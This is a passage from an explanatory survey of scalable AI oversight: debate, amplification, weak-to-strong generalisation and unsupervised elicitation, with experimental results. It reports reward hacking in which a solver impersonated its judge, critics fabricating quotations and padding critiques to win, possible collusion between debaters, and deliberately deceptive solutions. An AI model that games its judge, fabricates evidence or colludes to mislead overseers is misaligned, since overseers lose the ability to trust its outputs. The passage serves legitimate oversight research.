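The 2018 experiments worked despite this. The team could answer two-pass questions without X and soon did so almost perfectly, and better answers to easy questions then improved the answers to harder ones. In some tasks the program also declined to answer when it detected contradictions between X's replies. A human dividing a real task might not have this check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether errors would accumulate, and suggests training assistants to look for them or comparing several assistants.

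Comparing assistants helps less if they make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that all conclude that a new AI system isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of missing the problem, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in ten million. If all ten relied on the same assumption, and this had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance could be as high as 20%. Someone who combines the papers' conclusions has to know which assumptions they share, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods for dividing tasks don't deal with this satisfactorily. (Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, reduces the number of parts a person has to check, but it has the same difficulty with evidence of this kind.)

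### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, objects that a system can be dangerous even if everyone in it means well. In his example, a large group of good people carry out a computer program by hand, each writing a few symbols on paper according to a rule. If nobody understands what the program does, their good intentions don't affect what it does.

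He thinks iterated amplification would end up in this position if it worked at all. In his example, each assistant works for a single day, starting with only a knowledge of arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the end. He asks how a long series of such assistants could invent an advanced method of training neural networks. He can imagine them doing it by blindly following the steps of a more intelligent program, but then that program's goals would matter instead of theirs.

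Christiano replies that a system becomes misaligned because something in it is searching for ways to achieve a bad goal. He wants to start with weak assistants that do no such searching, combine them in a way that doesn't introduce it, and repeat. He says this case for safety does not rest on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He agrees that the approach would have failed if the assistants ended up running a misaligned search. He expects that enough people, each with limited time, could reach good enough answers by reasoning they understand. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

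They also disagree about copying. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but argues that only a very powerful AI system could produce one, and that such a system would already be dangerous. Christiano agrees that perfect copies are unrealistic, so he relies instead on the stronger team of human and assistants to inspect each new system for harmful behaviour before it becomes an assistant. This brings back the informed oversight problem, and Christiano says he would largely give up hope for his approach if that problem proved insoluble.

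### Where new knowledge could enter

Dividing a question lets an overseer think for longer and take in more material. This is enough when the answer follows from what the participants already know, as in a long calculation, but it does not by itself supply a fact that none of them has. In the 2018 experiments, all the facts came from look-ups, which returned the correct answer without involving X. In Yin and colleagues' method, the specialists together know the answer, even if none could find it alone.

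The overseer of the contract translation could divide the deposit clause into smaller questions, such as what *resolução* means and whether either party has to break the agreement first. This would make a long contract easier to handle, since assistants could check every other clause that mentions the deposit. But answering any subquestion about Portuguese requires knowledge of Portuguese, which the assistants lack if they have learned only from the overseer. A legal dictionary could supply the meaning of the word, just as the look-ups did in the experiments.

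An assistant built from a modern language model may already be able to explain what *resolução* means, because it was trained on a great deal of Portuguese. The overseer can then use its answer, but cannot tell whether the answer is true by dividing the question. The assistants might also work out the meaning from how lawyers use the word in a large collection of Portuguese documents. A big enough team could even do by hand the calculations through which a language model learns Portuguese, but then, as Yudkowsky describes, the team would get an answer that none of its members understands.

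Experiments and other measurements can supply new facts. In recursive reward modelling, trial and error can also produce a new idea, but the people judging it still need a way to tell whether it is right. Christiano's later proposal, learning the prior, addresses this gap by searching for background knowledge that the human can use when answering.

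## Having AI systems argue before a less informed judge

An overseer who cannot check an AI system's answer may learn more by hearing another system argue against it. People have to make a similar judgment when human experts disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice with no time to become an expert can reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe. He called this the novice/2-experts problem.

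### What a novice can go on

Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence for choosing between experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Only the arguments help much in choosing between two copies of the same AI system, because the copies have the same training, the same record and the same incentive to win. Asking more copies adds little. Goldman makes a similar point about a guru's followers, whose agreement is no extra evidence if they believe whatever the guru believes. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument.

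Goldman calls an expert's statement esoteric if the novice has no way to tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can find out. For most patients, a doctor's claim about what causes a rash is esoteric, but the claim that it will clear in three days is exoteric because they can wait and see.

A novice who can assess an argument's premises and see that they support the conclusion has a direct reason to believe it. This is rare, because novices can't assess most of an expert's premises. But a novice may have an indirect reason. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a much poorer sign of knowledge, since a speaker can be coached to give them. An AI system trained to win arguments might also learn to give such answers.

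Irving and colleagues propose a debate in which two AI systems narrow a specialized dispute until it depends on a statement the judge can check. This is meant to give the judge a direct reason for their decision.

### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version as a game.

1. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same one, receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same answer.
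3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, the system can simply answer questions without a debate.

In one example, someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one has no reply that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switched her answer to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali would still have beaten Alaska.

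The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, both systems do best by telling the truth. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether this holds in subjects where facts are hard to check. The two systems also have to be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute.

### Why disputing one branch can be enough

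Irving and colleagues explain this with an argument about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the numbers 0–7 and 8–15. She says four and three. Bob disputes the three.
2. She divides the three between 8–11 and 12–15, and says one and two. Bob disputes the two.
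3. She divides the two between 12–13 and 14–15, and says one and one. Bob disputes the claim about 14–15.
4. She says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes the claim about 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob could still have found the error. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong, so he can trace the error through smaller and smaller parts. If she had said there were six primes and divided that total correctly each time, Bob would have had no false claim to dispute.

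The judge does four small additions and tests one number. A range of about a million numbers would need to be halved only 20 times, and a range of a billion about 30 times. In iterated amplification, the human has to think of useful subquestions, but here Bob finds the part that matters.

### What the mathematical result assumes

Judging a single answer lets an overseer settle problems in NP, those with quickly checkable solutions. Each further round of debate can extend this. Suppose Alice makes a statement *x* about a question *q*, Bob makes a reply *y*, and the judge's verdict is *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which is 1 if Alice wins. She can be sure of winning if

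there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

More rounds add more alternating choices of this kind. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win a perfectly played game of Go with a limited number of turns. The judge only has to check that the moves follow the rules and count the final score.

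The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a fast program that always applies its test correctly. If the debaters reveal parts of a document or picture that the judge can't see in full, those parts must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy for what human judges might achieve.

One test of debate used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. Two programs that could see the whole picture then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% when the program arguing for a wrong digit had to commit to that digit in advance, and to 74.4% when it did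 not.

### Comparing debate with a single adviser

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. Consultancy resembles both ordinary chatbot use and training on human approval, because nobody argues the other side.

The comparison between debate and consultancy can be unfair, because in many experiments the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this makes consultancy artificially weak, since the system may be defending an answer it would never have given. They use open consultancy, in which the system chooses its own answer.

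They also note that debate did best in earlier experiments when the debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge. Its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding information for the judge rather than from exposing bad arguments.

### Human and AI judges in one study

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and related methods with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words. In the main debate condition, participants chose between the two statements, read a single debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about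 half of each group to start with a false belief about the general topic.

The table compares these participants with AI judges that had not been told what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
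| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. If people in that group had merely lost confidence in their first choice and guessed, they would have reached 50%, so doubt alone could account for about half of their gain.

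People who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy.

The results for AI judges are more mixed than the study's title suggests. Carro and colleagues think most of these models had already learned the facts in training, so debate could add little. When the researchers told models to start with a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The instructions to argue from the assigned belief but revise it if the debate gave strong reasons conflicted, so the models' answers may not show how they would revise beliefs of their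 own. Judging a debate may also be unlike the tasks given to models trained to answer questions directly.

The questions were short and factual, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well debate works on long technical arguments, where an overseer would need it most.

### Using debate to label answers

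Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak AI judge label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, since such labels could serve as rewards. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

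The judge's score was its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Compared with open consultancy, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one gain fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. Debate made no significant difference for the other two pairs.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pair where debate did not help, the judge checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It had started summarising the argument instead. Five pairs were too few to tell whether these conditions or general differences in ability explained the results.

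Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals did not help. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not close the gap either, because it added more advocacy but no independent check.

### Training systems to debate

A judge that labels existing answers well may do worse once a system is training to win its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to act as a critic, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest.

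Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the solver was trained on known correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the stability is valuable because developers who don't know the answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

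The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting it to short replies, the critic made up quotations from the solutions it was attacking. In that setting, letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Rebuttals may therefore help more during training, when critics have learned to mislead the judge, than they did in Elasky and colleagues' labelling test.

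Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic with known answers. It learned to recognise correct solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

### Whether judges can keep up

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how debate changes as AI systems become more capable. They rated models separately as judges and as debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, then compared these ratings with the models' general ability. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating a judge. On another set of questions, neither rating changed much with general ability.

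They then estimated how well oversight would work in stages, with a trusted model supervising a stronger one, which would then supervise a stronger one still. If the final model were 400 Elo points above the first in general ability, all the stages would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate, compared with at most 13.5% in three other oversight games. Success rates fell further for stronger systems. The estimate assumes that the debaters genuinely oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

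### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he could tell which part of Alice's count was wrong. But sometimes a debater knows a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. For example, a physicist who reads a plan for a perpetual motion machine knows it can't work, but may need days to find the mistake.

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate. Suppose Alice presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and Bob may dispute only one. If he has to guess, he has a 99% chance of disputing a true step and losing. Irving and colleagues suggest letting debaters inspect each other's internal computation, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover. But this would not help Bob find the flaw if Alice doesn't know where it is either. If Bob could win by saying only that there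 is a mistake somewhere, he could defeat any long argument, including a sound one.

The original proof avoids the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since worked on versions that need less. In doubly-efficient debate, as Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more.

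The same three researchers designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true, so it need not identify the false one. The prover must then pick an estimate to challenge and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example above, Bob could give every step a 99% chance of being true, and Alice could not exploit this without knowing where the flaw was. The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer.

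### Checking one system's claims at random

A person can also question a single AI system piece by piece, without help from a second one. In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier test a powerful prover's claim by asking questions. The verifier is normally a program that never makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to a human verifier who makes mistakes.

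In one example, a conference organiser checks a schedule by comparing randomly chosen requirements with fixed records. If the schedule breaks 100 of its 1,000 requirements, each check has a 10% chance of finding a conflict, whatever the AI system says in the schedule's defence. The schedule then has just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of passing 29 checks. But if the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of requirements that are met, even a perfect schedule has only about a 75% chance (0.99²⁹) of passing all 29. Extra checks therefore catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

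If the schedule breaks only one requirement, a random check has a 0.1% chance of finding the violation. A random check is therefore unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever the AI system does. Applying this result requires knowing how often a false claim could pass a check and how often the person checking makes mistakes. For a schedule, random selection provides the first figure, but it is hard to see what would provide it for most legal or scientific arguments. Their simulations used an AI model as the verifier, so they don't show how often people make mistakes.

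### What the judge still has to do

A judge in a debate only has to decide the last disputed point correctly, not answer the original question. This can be possible even when the judge doesn't know the terms. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics. Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that if the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, then the free functor must be unique. The researchers expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on this, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical.

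The judge must also be willing to give up a belief. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and a short debate may not change their minds. The judge also has to let one exposed falsehood decide the result, even if the same debater made another, more moving point.

Some questions require weighing many pieces of weak evidence. One debater can summarise them and the other can challenge any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are confident in this approach only when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition. If the right answer depends on a method of reasoning that the judge doesn't know, a debater first has to convince the judge that the method is sound, which may be impossible.

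In the Portuguese contract example, one system might translate *resolução* as "termination" and another might object that it means termination for breach. The objection shows the overseer which word matters, but without a dictionary or another source they trust, they may be unable to tell which system is right, however long the two argue. If both systems misread the clause in the same way, neither will point out the error.

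## Training on labels people can give and relying on generalisation

Even if a debate cannot settle what *resolução* means, a language model trained on Portuguese and English has probably learned what an accurate translation is, because that helps it predict text. The overseer may only need to indicate that they want accuracy, not teach the model the concept, and easy or partly wrong examples might be enough for that.

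An overseer can train a model on the labels they are able to give and hope that it generalises well to cases they can't judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that can write complicated code. Such a model should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked, even if the user can't. Training would then bring out an ability the model already has. The approach fails if the model instead learns to predict the overseer's labels, including the mistakes.

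### Easy cases and faulty labels

In easy-to-hard generalisation, the overseer labels only the cases they can judge reliably, and the model has to extend the pattern to harder ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the overseer labels the hard cases too, and some of the labels are wrong.

Suppose a parent who remembers only arithmetic is training a system to mark mathematics homework. The parent could mark the arithmetic correctly and leave the calculus blank. The labels would contain no errors, but they would fit both "this answer is right" and "this parent would accept this answer", so the system could learn either rule. Alternatively, the parent could mark everything and guess at the calculus. These labels would give the system some information about calculus, but they would fit the parent's opinions better than they fit the truth. If the parent makes the same mistake every time, the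 system could learn it as a rule, just as it could learn a demonstrator's habitual mistakes.

### How the 2023 experiment worked

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to study people supervising models more capable than themselves. No such models existed, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
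2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on these labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy, called the ceiling, estimates how well the student could do by using everything it knows.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (80 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.67, so the student has recovered two thirds of the gap. A PGR of 1 means that the faulty labels worked as well as correct ones, 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means that it is worse. Because the measure is relative, a student at 62% would also score 0.67 if its supervisor were at 60% and the ceiling at 63%.

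The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The researchers tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred, which is the job of a reward model in RLHF.

### Results by type of task

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
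|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Letting the student disagree with its supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size | Training a series of gradually larger models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations |

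Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting. But the results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align language models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques.

Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess puzzles. For chess, the researchers therefore added two models of intermediate size, with each model labelling the training data for the next one up. This improved the results for the largest students, but the same procedure helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on reward modelling. Training the student to predict the text of conversations raised the share of the gap recovered (PGR) for reward modelling by about 10 to 20 points, without using any information about which responses people preferred.

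The biggest improvement on language questions came from a change to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Ordinary training pulls the student's prediction towards the supervisor's label. The auxiliary confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture of the label and the student's own verdict:

target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's label + *α* × student's verdict.

The student's verdict is its prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and *α* is usually 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%. The student's verdict is 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Training pulls the student from 80% towards 65% instead of 30%, so its verdict stays at 1. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

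The confidence loss reinforces the student's predictions whether or not they are correct, so it can make the student worse. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used the small model GPT-2 to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters. On science questions, the loss raised the PGR from 46% to 61%. On BoolQ, a reading test, it lowered the PGR from 4% to −11%, which means the student did worse than its supervisor. With a better supervisor, the same loss raised the PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%.

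Lang and colleagues propose training the student to predict whether it knows the answer to each question. If it puts the probability above 80%, it learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This raised the PGR to 65% on the science questions and 15% on BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor. However, the researchers used correct answers from other datasets to train the student to make these predictions. The method therefore also relies on generalisation, because the student's ability to predict what it knows has to carry over to questions nobody can check. Lang and colleagues found that it carried over to other subjects and other levels of difficulty.

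### Why a student can beat its supervisor

To score higher than its supervisor on yes-or-no questions, a student model has to disagree mostly where the supervisor is wrong, because exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Suppose a supervisor answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and its student disagrees on 30. If the student corrects 25 of the supervisor's mistakes and gets 5 questions wrong that the supervisor had right, it scores 60 + 25 − 5 = 80. A student that never disagreed would score 60.

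Pretraining allows a student model to outperform the weaker model that labelled its training data. The correct answers follow patterns that a large model has already learned, so it needs few examples to recognise them. The supervisor's mistakes depend on the limitations of a particular small model, which pretraining gave the student no reason to learn. The student's existing knowledge therefore makes the errors look like exceptions, whereas pooling many demonstrators removes scattered errors by outvoting them. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

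Another of their tests suggests that training a model on faulty labels can make correct answers easier to read from its internal activity. The researchers read the answers using simple classifiers called linear probes. Probes trained on correct answers were right 72% of the time on average. After the model had been trained on the supervisor's faulty labels, similar probes were right 78% of the time. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82% accuracy.

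*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for models that predict numbers. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount they still disagree after training. The proof builds on one by Charikar and others, which can be pictured by treating each possible set of predictions as a point in space. The student can reach only a certain region, which has no dents or holes and contains the truth. Training moves the student to the point in this region nearest to the supervisor. If the supervisor is outside the region, this point must be closer to the truth than the supervisor is. For example, if the squared distance is 25 from the supervisor to the truth and 9 from the supervisor to the student, it is at most 16 from the student to the truth. The student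 avoids the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot represent.

For classifiers, Yao and colleagues prove only that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most an amount proportional to the square root of their disagreement. The student may be better or worse than the supervisor. Training reduces this disagreement, so too much training removes the student's chance to outperform the supervisor. A student that imitates its supervisor too closely also inherits any mismatch between the supervisor's confidence and accuracy.

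Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. On language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding the peak required the correct answers. They expect that with unlimited data, ordinary training would produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

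A student is also more likely to copy mistakes that are regular and easy to predict. The students in this experiment had not been trained to predict small models, but language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and may become very good at predicting human mistakes. A future model might therefore easily learn to answer as a human would, even when it could give a better answer. Burns and colleagues consider this an important reason their results may be too optimistic.

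The overseer of the contract translation could check some short Portuguese sentences with a phrase book, train the system on those, and hope that it translates the deposit clause equally accurately. Or they could judge every clause, including those they cannot check. They might approve "resolution" every time *resolução* appears, and the system could easily learn such a regular mistake, which would probably do more harm than scattered errors.

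### Training without any outside labels

If the model already has the concept, it may be possible to do without the overseer's labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model. It gives each set of labels a score,

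*U* = *α* × Σ log *P*(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others.

Suppose the model has to label four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the opposite of each. There are 16 ways to label them, but only four if exactly one claim in each opposing pair is true. One of these four rates honesty and cheating as more harmless, and another rates lying and correct code as more harmless. In both, the labels for one pair are a poor guide to the labels for the other. That leaves the sensible labelling and its reverse. Both are consistent, but the model's understanding of the word "harmless" makes the sensible one more likely.

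With thousands of examples, it is impossible to try every combination. ICM therefore builds up the labels gradually.

1. It labels a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to an earlier one, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the current labels.
3. If two labels contradict each other, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
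4. It accepts the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount *d*, it accepts the change with probability exp(−*d*/*T*). The number *T* shrinks during the search, so harmful changes become less and less likely to be accepted.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, and the researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on labels from outside.

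| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | Individual people's judgements | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

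People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM brought out an ability they could not have demonstrated. Wen and colleagues write that they were very sceptical of these results at first. They reran the method on a file with the correct labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. They also trained models on labels with random errors that were as accurate overall as ICM's. These models did substantially worse, so tolerance of label errors alone does not explain the good results.

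The researchers then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant did about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels. It was better at conversation and safety but worse at mathematics and programming. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison partly reflects what that model was trained to reward.

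ICM did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to choose the better poem, and its existing concept of a good poem did not match this definition. A few labels from the overseer would have provided information about the definition that searching for coherence could not.

A model may also find a set of labels that is coherent but about the wrong thing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested both unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on datasets designed to cause such failures. All the methods did worse when some feature other than truth was highly noticeable. Some also had trouble when the training examples were unbalanced, and they were often overconfident about questions of value. Combining several predictors helped but did not solve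 the problem. The paper concludes that earlier tests may have given overoptimistic results because their datasets were too tidy. In real use, people might not notice the failure because they would have no correct labels to compare against.

### Coherence as a preference for simple explanations

A model can become more accurate without new information. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the improvement comes from information the model already learned in pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set.

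In one of their examples, a model predicts which sauces someone has with burgers and with chips. It gives a probability of 30% to mayonnaise with both, and 17.5% to each of four other combinations, in which the burgers have mustard or some other sauce and the chips have ketchup or some other sauce. Mayonnaise is the least likely answer to each question separately, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, but mayonnaise with both is the most likely combination. Its coherence is log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

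These numbers also measure simplicity. An efficient code based on the model's expectations would need about 1.74 bits to describe the first combination and 2.51 bits for the second. Choosing the more coherent answers therefore means choosing the shorter description. Statisticians use regularisation, a penalty on complicated explanations, to stop a model from learning accidental patterns in its data.

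Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for cases where some correct labels are available. If describing a full set of answers takes *b* bits, and someone compares it with *N* randomly chosen correct labels, then with probability 1 − *δ* the accuracy on those labels differs from the accuracy on the full set by at most

√[(2*b* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/*δ*)) / (2*N*)].

With 1,000 correct labels and *δ* = 0.05, the difference is at most 15 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 20 bits to describe, and 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. The guarantee is most useful when the correct answers have a short description, meaning the model already assigns high probability to something close to the truth, so a pretrained model is a sensible choice. The method should do badly when the model assigns high probability to wrong answers instead, for instance because it has learned a popular and consistent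 set of misconceptions.

The researchers also prove that, among penalties of its kind, coherence maximises a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. Another method could still do better on typical tasks. They only conjecture why optimising coherence works without any correct labels. ICM closely resembles the procedure they analyse, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

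In one experiment, a very small model judged GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, some of which GPT-5 had deliberately made wrong but convincing. The small model scored the deceptive solutions higher when it judged them by how likely they seemed, but scored the honest ones higher when it judged them by how much solutions to related problems helped to predict each other. In another experiment, a model with a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to school mathematics problems to make them more coherent, and its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but someone without the answers couldn't have known which round that was. In early trials, some runs settled on a narrow set of answers that were coherent but often wrong, so the researchers had to keep bringing in the model's original predictions.

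### The problem of testing with known answers

All these experiments measured success against answers that the researchers already had. When a task is beyond everyone's ability, nobody can calculate the PGR or discover that the model has learned the wrong concept. A model's ability on tasks with known answers may also be unusually easy to bring out, because people have often written about these tasks online and the pretraining data includes examples of them done well. Burns and colleagues tested this with an image model pretrained without category labels, which still did significantly better than AlexNet, the older image classifier that supervised it. This is encouraging, but people can already sort pictures into categories, and AlexNet had learned from their labels.

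Bowkis and colleagues apply the objection to a plan for automating alignment research. Under this plan, each generation of AI systems would do research to make the next one safe and help to assess whether it was safe to deploy. The next generation would then do a larger share of the research. Some of this research involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so developers might train the systems on easier tasks and rely on generalisation.

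Developers may want a system to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They can't easily judge such designs, so they train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests. It might learn what makes models honest and use this to design a better experiment. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it may learn only to predict the results of bad tests. Developers could tell which it had learned only if they could judge the new experiment, or if they understood generalisation well enough to predict what the system would learn. Judging the experiment would again require debate, dividing tasks or another form of scalable oversight, and nobody yet has a theory of generalisation that would allow such predictions.

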